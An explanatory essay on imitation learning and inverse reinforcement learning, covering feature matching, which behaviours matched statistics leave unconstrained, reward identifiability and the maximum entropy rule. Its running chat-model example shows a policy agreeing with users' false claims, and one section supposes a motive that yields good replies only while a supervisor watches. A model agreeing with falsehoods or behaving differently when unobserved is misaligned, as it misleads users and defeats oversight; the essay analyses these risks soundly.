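# What a policy trained to match demonstrator statistics leaves unconstrained

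## What does it mean to match a demonstrator's statistics?

Imitation learning methods train a machine to behave as a person does, using records of the person's behaviour. Engineers use them when a task is easier to show than to specify. An early success was ALVINN, a driving project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network, which had one hidden layer of five units, turned camera images into driving actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that ALVINN drove across North America. Developers of chat models use the same idea when they train a model on replies people wrote.

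A machine can imitate a person by copying each action, or by matching the person only on average and only in chosen respects. For example, a car might keep to the right lane as often as the driver did, or a chat model might write replies as long, on average, as the person's. Averages like these are the demonstrator's statistics. A machine can match all of them and still differ from the person in ways that nobody measured.

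### Terms

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a car, the situation is the road and the traffic, and the action is a turn of the wheel. For a chat model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is usually the whole reply y, so the policy is the set of probabilities π(y | x). The *demonstrator* is the person or group whose behaviour provides the statistics to match. A *trajectory* is one run of behaviour from start to finish, such as every position and steering choice in a single trip, or a prompt and its reply.

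A *feature* is a number computed from behaviour, and a *moment* is the average of a feature over the behaviour a policy produces. For example, if a feature equals 1 while a car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, its moment is the share of time the car spends in that lane. If the feature is the number of words in a reply, its moment is the mean reply length. Much of the literature calls moments "feature expectations".

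*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

If a driver always takes the motorway at a certain fork, the entropy of that choice is 0. If the driver takes either road with equal probability, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two options. If the driver takes the motorway nine times in ten, it is about 0.33.

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

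D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is zero only when p and q are the same, and swapping them can change its value. It is 0.37 when p is the nine-in-ten driver and q is the even-handed driver, and 0.51 when they are swapped. In language-model training, q is often the model before the current step, so the divergence measures how far that step has moved the model.

### Abbeel and Ng's guarantee

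The classic argument for matching averages comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It starts from the observation that people who drive well cannot write down how they weigh speed, following distance and choice of lane against one another. In reinforcement learning terms, they cannot state their reward function, the rule that scores each state of the world.

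Abbeel and Ng assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some such reward, and that it is a weighted sum of known features: R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and w lists the weights. Nobody knows w. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, and a discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. Write μ(π) for the discounted moments of a policy π, that is, the expected value of Σ γᵗφ(sₜ), and μ_E for the demonstrator's. The guarantee then takes two lines:

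expected total reward of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, whenever ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first line holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that ‖w‖ is at most 1. If the moments match exactly, ε is zero and the two policies earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. So the learner doesn't have to find out how the demonstrator trades one feature off against another. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the same derivation for features of actions as well as states.

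To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and searches for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection, and searches for weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy collected so far. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. The result can be a mixture, which picks one policy from the collection at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout.

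They tried this in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). Five features showed which lane the car was in or whether it was off the road, and ten showed the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The table gives the share of time that six of these features were each active in two of the styles.

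| Feature | Nice, demonstrator | Nice, learned | Nasty, demonstrator | Nasty, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Off road, left | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Left lane | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.105 |
| Middle lane | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.467 | 0.320 |
| Right lane | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.470 | 0.576 |
| Off road, right | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

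The policy learned from the nice driver matches its demonstrator closely. The one learned from the nasty driver matches rather loosely, spending about 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for thirty rounds, then picked each policy by inspection. They judged only qualitatively that the policies reproduced every driving style, since the experiment had no true reward for scoring them.

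The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the reward also has a part r(s) that no weighting of them can express, Abbeel and Ng state that the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest magnitude of r, which they describe as graceful degradation. If r always lies between −b and b, two policies with identical moments can differ by as much as 2b/(1−γ) in total reward, or 2b per step. This difference is small when b is small, but the theorem doesn't limit b, and b can't be estimated from the matched moments.

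For example, suppose a demonstrator on an empty two-lane road picks a lane at random at the start of each trip and stays in it, while the learner also starts in a random lane but swaps lanes every second. At every moment each car is equally likely to be in either lane, so the lane moments agree exactly, even though a passenger would find the learner's constant lane changes unacceptable. Abbeel and Ng's introduction includes "not changing lanes too often" among the things a driver weighs, but none of their fifteen features measures it.

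*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital article by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two further limits. First, a policy that matches the demonstrator's averages will not outperform the demonstrator, and it picks up every quirk that the features can measure. Second, the argument assumes that the learner can match the demonstrator. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot learn how. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from the learner, and a learner trained to try to collect them may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human by other means.

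### Copying, matching and preference tuning

Matching averages sits between two more familiar ways of training on human behaviour.

*Behaviour cloning* copies actions one by one. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrator and adjust the policy to make the recorded actions more probable. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual form, in which training minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the demonstrations. For language models this is supervised fine-tuning, which works through each reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Osa and colleagues point out one known weakness, which is that the learner often meets states the demonstrations don't cover.

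In *matching chosen averages*, engineers choose a list of features, compute the demonstrator's average for each, run the policy, and adjust it until its own averages match. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. The model writes several continuations of a text, a frozen copy of the model converts each into a long list of numbers, and the update favours continuations that bring the average of these lists closer to the list for the real text. On coding and translation tasks, this gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning. The paper uses far more than fifteen features and matches them separately for each prompt, which is a much tighter constraint than matching an average over all driving.

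*Preference tuning* trains a model on people's judgements of behaviour instead of examples of it. In the standard recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers start from a model that can already follow instructions, ask people which of two replies is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred replies higher. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs.

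Around the time of ChatGPT's release, by Lambert's account, the recipe took roughly 10,000 written examples for the instruction stage, 100,000 comparisons for the reward model and another 100,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. The usual formula linking comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

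where r is the score. Developers draw up no list of features here. Helpfulness, honesty and whatever else moved the people comparing the replies all end up in one number, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, puts the contrast briefly: fine-tuning on examples teaches form, and preference tuning teaches taste.

### Why settle for averages

There are two reasons to match a handful of averages, even though this seems to waste data when we have full records of what the demonstrator did.

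One is that averages are cheap to estimate. Abbeel and Ng proved that, for k features, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrated trajectories to come within ε of the demonstrator's reward with probability 1 − δ. The number of possible states appears nowhere in the formula, and neither does the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. Only the number of features does. As a practical figure the bound is very cautious: with 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum reward and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 19,000 trajectories, whereas the driving experiment used one per style.

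Abbeel and Ng tested feature matching on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, using 64 features, one for each block of cells. They compared it with a learner that copied the demonstrator's move in any cell it had seen and moved at random elsewhere. Feature matching came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the copier needed. The comparison somewhat favored feature matching, because the feature-matching learner could plan with full knowledge of how the grid worked, which the copier did not use.

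The other reason is that much of what a demonstrator does is not worth copying. Traffic differs on every trip, so a car that replayed the recorded steering would crash. A person answering a question could have phrased the answer in many ways. Matching averages lets the learner act differently when circumstances differ, and if the engineer has chosen the features well, the learner achieves the demonstrator's performance without copying the incidental detail.

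The same freedom makes the method ambiguous. Each added feature raises the number of demonstrations needed, which is a reason to keep the list short, but many policies can match a short list. Osa and colleagues observe that infinitely many distributions typically share a given set of feature averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made the same criticism of Abbeel and Ng's method, which gives no rule for choosing among the policies that match, and proposed taking the one with the highest entropy. But any such rule determines aspects of the policy's behaviour that the demonstrator's averages don't constrain. Once the chosen averages match, which other behaviours are still free, what determines them in practice, and how could anyone tell?

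## Which behaviours stay free once the chosen statistics match?

Suppose a user tells a chat model something false, such as that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. The model's reply can be long or short, and can agree with the claim or correct it. The demonstrator writes a long reply 70% of the time, and agrees with the claim 5% of the time at either length. The *starting model*, the model before training on the demonstrator's statistics, writes a long reply 40% of the time. It agrees in 30% of its long replies and 10% of its short ones, or 18% overall.

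Engineers now train the model only to match how often the demonstrator writes long replies. The model has to write long replies 70% of the time, but it could do this while never agreeing with the user or while always agreeing. The last two columns of the table show these two policies.

| Kind of reply | Demonstrator | Starting model | Length matched, never agrees | Length matched, always agrees |
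|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, agrees | 3.5% | 12% | 0% | 70% |
| Long, corrects | 66.5% | 28% | 70% | 0% |
| Short, agrees | 1.5% | 6% | 0% | 30% |
| Short, corrects | 28.5% | 54% | 30% | 0% |
| All long replies | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| All agreeing replies | 5% | 18% | 0% | 100% |

Mixing these two policies can give any agreement rate from 0 to 100%. The *feasible set* is all policies with the required statistics, and a behaviour is *free* if its frequency varies across that set.

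Next, the engineers also match the share of replies that are both long and agreeing, which is 3.5% for the demonstrator (5% of 70%). This fixes the agreement rate in long replies at 5%. The remaining 30% of replies are short, and the model may agree in all or none of them, so overall agreement can be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%. The narrower range is a little misleading, because the matched statistics still don't constrain agreement within short replies at all.

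The starting model's behaviour doesn't affect these limits, but its behaviour and the training method can both affect where a trained model ends up within them.

### When matching fixes an average

Let p(y) be the probability that a policy produces behaviour y, where there are n possible behaviours. Engineers match the averages of features f₁, …, f_k, and want to know about some other feature g, such as one that equals 1 when the reply agrees and 0 when it doesn't. Matching fixes the average of g for every possible demonstrator only if g is a weighted sum of the matched features plus a constant:

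g(y) = c₀ + c₁f₁(y) + … + c_k f_k(y) for every behaviour y

If such weights exist, every policy in the feasible set has the same average of g. Averaging both sides gives c₀ + c₁m₁ + … + c_k m_k, where the m's are the demonstrator's moments, which all of these policies match.

Now suppose no such weights exist. Treat each feature as a list of n numbers, one per behaviour, and find the weighted sum that comes closest to g by least squares. It leaves a remainder d(y), which is not zero everywhere. Least-squares remainders have three useful properties here:

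Σ d(y) = 0, Σ d(y)fᵢ(y) = 0 for every matched feature, and Σ d(y)g(y) = Σ d(y)² > 0

For any demonstrator who gives every behaviour positive probability, we can change each p(y) to p(y) + t·d(y), using a small enough positive t that no probability becomes negative. The probabilities still add up to 1 and the matched averages stay the same, but the average of g rises by t·Σ d(y)², so g is free.

In the example with two matched statistics, both matched features equal 0 for every short reply, so no weighted sum of them can distinguish short agreements from short corrections. The remainder is +½ for a short agreement and −½ for a short correction. Starting from the demonstrator, a policy can move up to 28.5 percentage points of probability from short corrections to short agreements, or up to 1.5 points the other way. This gives the same limits as before, 33.5% and 3.5%.

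A behaviour can stay free even if it correlates with a matched statistic in the demonstrator's writing. For example, the demonstrator might cite a source in nearly all long replies and hardly ever in short ones. A model that matches the demonstrator's length still doesn't have to cite anything, because citing is not a weighted sum of length and a constant.

With n behaviours, n − 1 probabilities are free to vary independently. Each matched feature reduces that number by one, unless it is a weighted sum of the features already matched and a constant.

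| Matched statistics | Free dimensions | Range of overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0% to 100% |
| Length | 2 | 0% to 100% |
| Length, and long-and-agreeing | 1 | 3.5% to 33.5% |
| These two, and overall agreement | 0 | 5% |

Matching length removed a dimension without narrowing the range of agreement at all, so counting dimensions is a poor guide to any particular behaviour, though it does give a sense of scale. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 tokens, and matching a thousand features removes a thousand dimensions from a space with roughly that many.

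### How far a free behaviour can move

The range of a free behaviour is the answer to a *linear programme*, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums. Find the largest and smallest values of Σ p(y)g(y), subject to

p(y) ≥ 0, Σ p(y) = 1, and Σ p(y)fᵢ(y) = mᵢ for each matched feature

A second way to get the same limits shows more clearly why some ranges are narrow. If a weighted sum of the matched features plus a constant is at least as large as g for every behaviour, then its average, which depends only on the matched moments, is an upper bound on the average of g. Linear programming theory guarantees that the lowest such upper bound is the true maximum and the highest lower bound is the true minimum. In the example, a reply that agrees is either short or both long and agreeing, so agreement is at most (1 − long) + (long and agreeing),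 which averages 1 − 0.7 + 0.035 = 0.335. Agreement is also at least (long and agreeing), which averages 0.035. When weighted sums of the matched features bound a behaviour closely from above and below, its average can vary only slightly, even if no weighted sum reproduces the behaviour exactly.

The programme also works when matching is imperfect. If the engineers match each of the two statistics only to within one percentage point, agreement can range from 2.5% to 35.5%.

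The statistics permit values up to these limits, but a trained model may be nowhere near them. A linear programme can always reach its maximum with a policy that uses at most k + 1 different behaviours, so in a realistic case the extreme policy would repeat the same handful of replies. Still, without some further assumption there is no reason to prefer one value in the range to another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) face a similar problem with reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They follow the economists Manski and Tamer in describing the ambiguity that the data leave, whereas others add assumptions until only one answer fits.

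Matching a rate of zero fixes much more of the policy's behaviour than the dimension count would suggest. Suppose the engineers match length and overall agreement. If the demonstrator agreed half the time, the share of the policy's replies that are both long and agreeing could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. At the demonstrator's actual rate of 5%, it could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. If the demonstrator never agreed, it would have to be exactly 0, and so would the rate of every special kind of agreement, such as flattering agreement or agreement with dangerous claims. The proof above doesn't cover this last case because it assumes the demonstrator gives every behaviour some probability, and a behaviour with probability zero has none to subtract.

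A sample can't establish that a rate is exactly zero. If a demonstrator writes 300 replies and never agrees with a false claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A model that agrees with false claims 1% of the time might also do so only in one kind of conversation.

### Situations the policy rarely or never meets

The chat model in the example replies once, but a driver makes a long series of choices, and each affects which situations come next. For tasks like this, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* μ(s, a), the discounted share of time that it spends taking action a in situation s. Every discounted average is a weighted sum of these shares. The shares also have to be consistent with how the environment works, so for every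 situation s,

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)ν(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′)P(s | s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′, ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of arriving in s after taking action a′ in s′. In other words, a policy can only spend time in a situation if it starts there or gets there from somewhere else. These constraints are linear too, so a linear programme again gives the range of any free behaviour, with μ in place of p.

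In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) compute the full set of moments that policies can achieve. The set is convex, and its corners mark its limits. They did this for small, known environments and expect that the exact calculation will not scale to large ones, so engineers would have to approximate the range of achievable moments for a realistic task.

To get a policy back from its occupancy measure, divide the share of time spent on each action by the total time spent in that situation:

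π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′)

Calculating an action's probability in a situation means dividing how often the policy takes that action there by how often it reaches the situation, with both counts discounted. For a situation that the policy never reaches, this is zero divided by zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give every action equal probability in this case, and they note that the choice is arbitrary. So even matching every discounted average would leave the policy's behaviour in those situations unconstrained. A car that learned on dry roads could do anything in a skid, and nobody would find out until it skidded.

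Behaviour in rare situations is nearly as free. If a policy reaches some situation in one run in a thousand, changing its behaviour there can alter only the rest of those runs, so the average of any feature moves by at most a thousandth of that feature's full range. Suppose that one false claim in a thousand is about medicines, and that engineers have matched the model's overall rate of agreeing with false claims to the demonstrator's 5%. The model could agree with every false claim about medicines and 4.9% of the others, and still match. If it kept agreeing with 5% of the others, its overall rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. That is too small to detect against an estimate of the demonstrator's rate from 1,000 replies, which has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

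More demonstrations only partly solve this problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that one form of the method learns a policy close to the demonstrator's if it has enough demonstrations. But they measure closeness as an average over situations, weighted by how often the demonstrator meets each one, so a large error in a rare situation barely affects the average.

### Many motives fit the same behaviour

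A demonstrator's reasons for behaving in a certain way are similarly ambiguous. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a demonstrator's reward function from their behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm includes such a step, but they point out that it doesn't necessarily recover the right reward.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that an observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the reward fits any demonstrator without explaining the behaviour.

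Many less trivial rewards fit as well. One way to produce them is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The policy gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it, discounted by one more step, so the two amounts cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting situation, and the policy cannot change it. The reward can also change through *redistribution*, which shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

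The total ambiguity depends on the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues consider demonstrators who sometimes choose worse actions, with probabilities that follow a known exponential formula. A complete record of such a demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, only shaping is left. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one free number then remains for each situation. On a grid of 36 cells with four moves in each, the demonstrator's policy leaves 36 of the reward function's 144 numbers free.

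How often a demonstrator makes a mistake is evidence of how bad they think it is. A rate of zero tightly constrains conduct but gives little evidence of how strong the motive behind it is. Someone who never agrees with false claims might mildly prefer correcting people, or might regard agreement as unthinkable.

None of this matters if the learned reward is used only where it was learned. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that all the rewards that fit an imperfect demonstrator of this kind rank policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor don't change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that changing the starting states does no harm either.

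### When two motives lead to different conduct

Suppose a supervisor reads everything the demonstrator writes and approves of corrections. The demonstrator may want users to learn the truth, or only want the supervisor's approval. Both motives produce the same replies while the supervisor is reading, but they may produce different replies if the supervisor stops.

Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies alike in an environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Shaping depends on the discount factor, and redistribution depends on the probabilities of the outcomes. Two rewards can therefore rank all policies alike in the demonstrator's environment but rank some policies differently in another.

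Their example of a change in outcomes is a slippery grid. An agent that tries to step right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for a straight step right and 0 for either rightward diagonal, while another gives -1 for the straight step and 2 for either diagonal. Both give leftward steps the same values with the sign reversed. On the slippery grid, the reward for trying to go right averages 1 under either function, so the two produce identical behaviour. On a grid where moves never slip, an agent with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

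A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose an agent can go straight to its goal for a reward of 5, or take a detour through one other place for no reward. We then add 90 to the reward for entering the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and the agent goes straight to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, and the agent takes the detour.

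The third case is a rule that no longer applies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a demonstrator with two options, worth 0 and 2, and a rule that limits the better option to 75% of choices. The demonstrator chooses it exactly 75% of the time, but would choose it 88% of the time without the rule. An observer who didn't know about the rule would conclude that the options differ in value by only 1.1, and would still predict 75% after the rule was removed.

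Skalse and Abate prove that if the outcome probabilities change at all, even in a single situation, the rewards that fit the demonstrator can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. There are two reasons to discount this worst-case result somewhat. First, it covers all rewards, including very contrived ones, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a method which looks for simple rewards may do better if the true reward is probably simple. Second, it relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that depend only on the situation and the action, and still find that a learned reward carries over reliably to all nearby environments and all limits on conduct only if it equals the true one up to a constant.

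The most direct remedy is to watch people with the same motives in different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a check that engineers can run in advance. Each demonstrator's policy leaves one unknown number per situation, and because both demonstrators have the same reward, the two sets of unknowns must satisfy a shared set of linear equations. If those equations leave just one number undetermined, the reward is known up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators is enough if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, a driver's fondness for sunshine doesn't affect how they drive, because their actions can't change the weather.

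Another remedy is to assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of a few listed features. Rolland and colleagues find that a shorter list makes the reward easier to identify. But matching fewer features also leaves more behaviour free.

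## What does the maximum entropy rule choose for the free behaviours?

Whatever features engineers match, training has to end at a single policy in the feasible set. The best-known general rule for picking one, from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those with the required averages. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, called this distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The paper is about the physics of heat, where a physicist may know the average energy of a gas but nothing about any one molecule. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an introduction to that paper, Jaynes showed that thermodynamic entropy and the entropy Shannon defined for messages follow from the same logic.

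Jaynes later taught the rule with a die that averages 4.5 over many rolls, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many different sets of probabilities give this average, including one where the die shows only 4s and 5s, equally often. Under the maximum entropy rule, each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the face one lower, so the probabilities rise from 5% for a 1 to 35% for a 6.

### Where the exponential comes from

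As before, p(y) is the probability of behaviour y, and the demonstrator's average for feature fᵢ is mᵢ. We want the p that maximises −Σ p(y) ln p(y) while its probabilities add up to 1 and its averages equal the m's. Lagrange's method adds a multiple of each constraint to the quantity being maximised:

L = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σᵢ λᵢ[Σ p(y)fᵢ(y) − mᵢ] + μ[Σ p(y) − 1]

The λ's and μ are the multipliers. At the maximum, a tiny change in any one p(y) makes no difference to L, so the derivative is zero:

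−ln p(y) − 1 + Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(y) + μ = 0

Solving for p(y), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p(y) = exp(Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(y′)) over all behaviours y′

Two behaviours with the same matched features therefore get the same probability, however much they differ otherwise. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) carry out this derivation for a policy in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*. In their version, Z sums over the actions available in each situation, so each situation has its own Z.

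We can reach the same place by a different road. Start from the exponential formula and ask which λ's make the demonstrator's recorded replies most probable. The average log-probability per reply is

ℓ(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢmᵢ − ln Z(λ)

The slope of the average log-likelihood in the direction of λᵢ is the demonstrator's average mᵢ minus the model's average of fᵢ. The function has a single peak, where every slope is zero and the averages therefore match. So fitting the multipliers to match the averages is maximum likelihood estimation. In practice, engineers raise λᵢ when the model's average is below mᵢ, lower it when the average is above mᵢ, and repeat.

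### Half of all false claims

In the running example, a uniform start treats the four kinds of reply as equally likely before any matching. If the engineers match only length, the multiplier on long replies is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they also match the share of replies that are long and agree, the multipliers are about 1.49 on long replies and −2.94 on long replies that agree.

| Kind of reply | Demonstrator | Maximum entropy, length matched | Maximum entropy, long-and-agreeing share matched too |
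|---|---|---|---|
| Long, agrees | 3.5% | 35% | 3.5% |
| Long, corrects | 66.5% | 35% | 66.5% |
| Short, agrees | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Short, corrects | 28.5% | 15% | 15% |
| All agreeing replies | 5% | 50% | 18.5% |

When only length is matched, the policy agrees with half of all false claims. Matching the second statistic as well reproduces the demonstrator's long replies exactly, but the policy still agrees with half of the false claims it answers briefly. It therefore agrees with 18.5% of false claims overall, compared with 5% for the demonstrator.

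"Noncommittal" means something different for a forecast than for a policy. A forecaster who lacks information can put the chance of agreement at 50% without committing to much, but a policy that agrees with false claims 50% of the time misleads half the users who make them. A policy that is noncommittal about a trait behaves randomly on it, and people seldom behave randomly on traits that matter to them. Someone who corrects a false claim usually does so for a reason that also applies to the next one.

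The driver from the first section, who picked a lane at random and stayed in it, is another example. If engineers match only the share of time in each lane, and the car can change lanes every second, the maximum entropy policy picks a lane by coin toss every second. It changes lanes every two seconds on average, though the demonstrator never changed lanes.

Hussein and colleagues use the contrast between purposeful and random behaviour to weight demonstrations. Their method chooses the weights that make the resulting maximum entropy policy least random. In a test on a five-by-five grid with two correct demonstrations and one random one, it gave the random one zero weight, and the learned policy was 92% accurate.

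### Maximum entropy for drivers

Ziebart and colleagues brought Jaynes's rule into imitation learning in 2008 by applying it to whole trajectories. When the environment has no randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory. The multipliers w now double as reward weights. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a route e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds, because the feature averages match. A driver's mistakes become improbable but not impossible, which suits the noisy driving records that Ziebart and colleagues had in mind.

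In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. Their model predicted a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the first part of a trip. Randomness does no harm here, because a forecast of someone else's turn should spread probability over the turns they might take.

Computing Z means summing over every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms only approximated the averages needed for fitting. Their exact method works forwards from the start and backwards from the end, reusing partial sums. It learned rewards better than the approximations did.

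They also point out that the 2008 formula for random environments rested on a heuristic argument. That formula multiplies exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probability of the environment's random outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5, or toss a fair coin for 10 or nothing, which has the same average reward. The sure option has weight e⁵, or about 148, and the gamble has weight ½e⁰ + ½e¹⁰, or about 11,014. The formula therefore predicts that the agent gambles 98.7% of the time. It also predicts that more than 99.99% of the gambles succeed, which no policy can bring about with a fair coin. Because the formula weights lucky outcomes as though the agent could choose them, a policy built on it seeks out risk.

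Maximising the plain entropy of trajectories causes a related problem. Gleave and Toyer split that entropy into the randomness of the agent's actions and the randomness of what the environment does next. An agent can increase the second by choosing actions with unpredictable results, so the rule would favour those actions only because their results are unpredictable.

The causal version, which Ziebart introduced in 2010, keeps only the first part:

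H_causal = Σ γᵗ H(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Each term is the entropy of an action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The policy that maximises this sum, subject to matching the feature averages, follows from working backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the value of being in s. This version averages over chance outcomes before taking any exponential. The sure reward and the gamble both have a Q of 5, so the agent takes each half the time. The two versions are the same when an action always has the same result, and also in the running example, where the policy makes a single choice.

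The causal version corrects how the rule handles luck, and it leaves the free behaviours as random as they were.

### The case for the rule

Jaynes defended the maximum entropy rule as honest because any other distribution with the same averages is more definite about something the data don't reveal. His 1957 paper therefore calls the maximum entropy estimates "the best estimates that could have been made", whether or not experiment confirms them. This is a claim about what a reasoner is entitled to believe, and it doesn't guarantee that the belief is close to the truth.

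A second defence of the rule is that nearly all the sequences of replies that satisfy the constraint have frequencies close to those that maximise entropy. The number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly as e^(NH), where N is the number of replies and H is the entropy of the frequencies. Among sequences of 1,000 replies in which exactly 700 are long, for example, roughly 10²¹⁴ times as many have 50% agreement at both lengths as have 5%. Jaynes named an essay after this effect, *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (written in 1979, reprinted in 1989). The count is correct, but it is relevant to a real demonstrator only if every sequence is equally likely to begin with, and a person's replies aren't a random draw from all possible sequences.

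I find the worst-case argument more persuasive as a defence of the rule for forecasting.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, present the maximum entropy rule as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities q, and Nature picks any distribution in the feasible set. When y occurs, the forecaster loses −ln q(y), which is large if q gave y a low probability.

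The maximum entropy distribution p* has a lower worst-case expected loss than any other forecast. Its loss on an outcome y, −ln p*(y), equals ln Z minus a weighted sum of the matched features, so its expected loss depends only on the matched moments. A forecaster who announces p* therefore has expected loss H(p*), whichever distribution with those moments Nature picks. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, Nature can pick p* itself, and the expected loss is then greater than H(p*).

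When only length is matched, a forecaster who announces p* has an average loss of 1.30 per reply, whichever feasible demonstrator produces the replies. A forecaster who announces the true demonstrator's probabilities has an average loss of 0.81 if the replies come from that demonstrator, but 3.61 if they come from one that always agrees.

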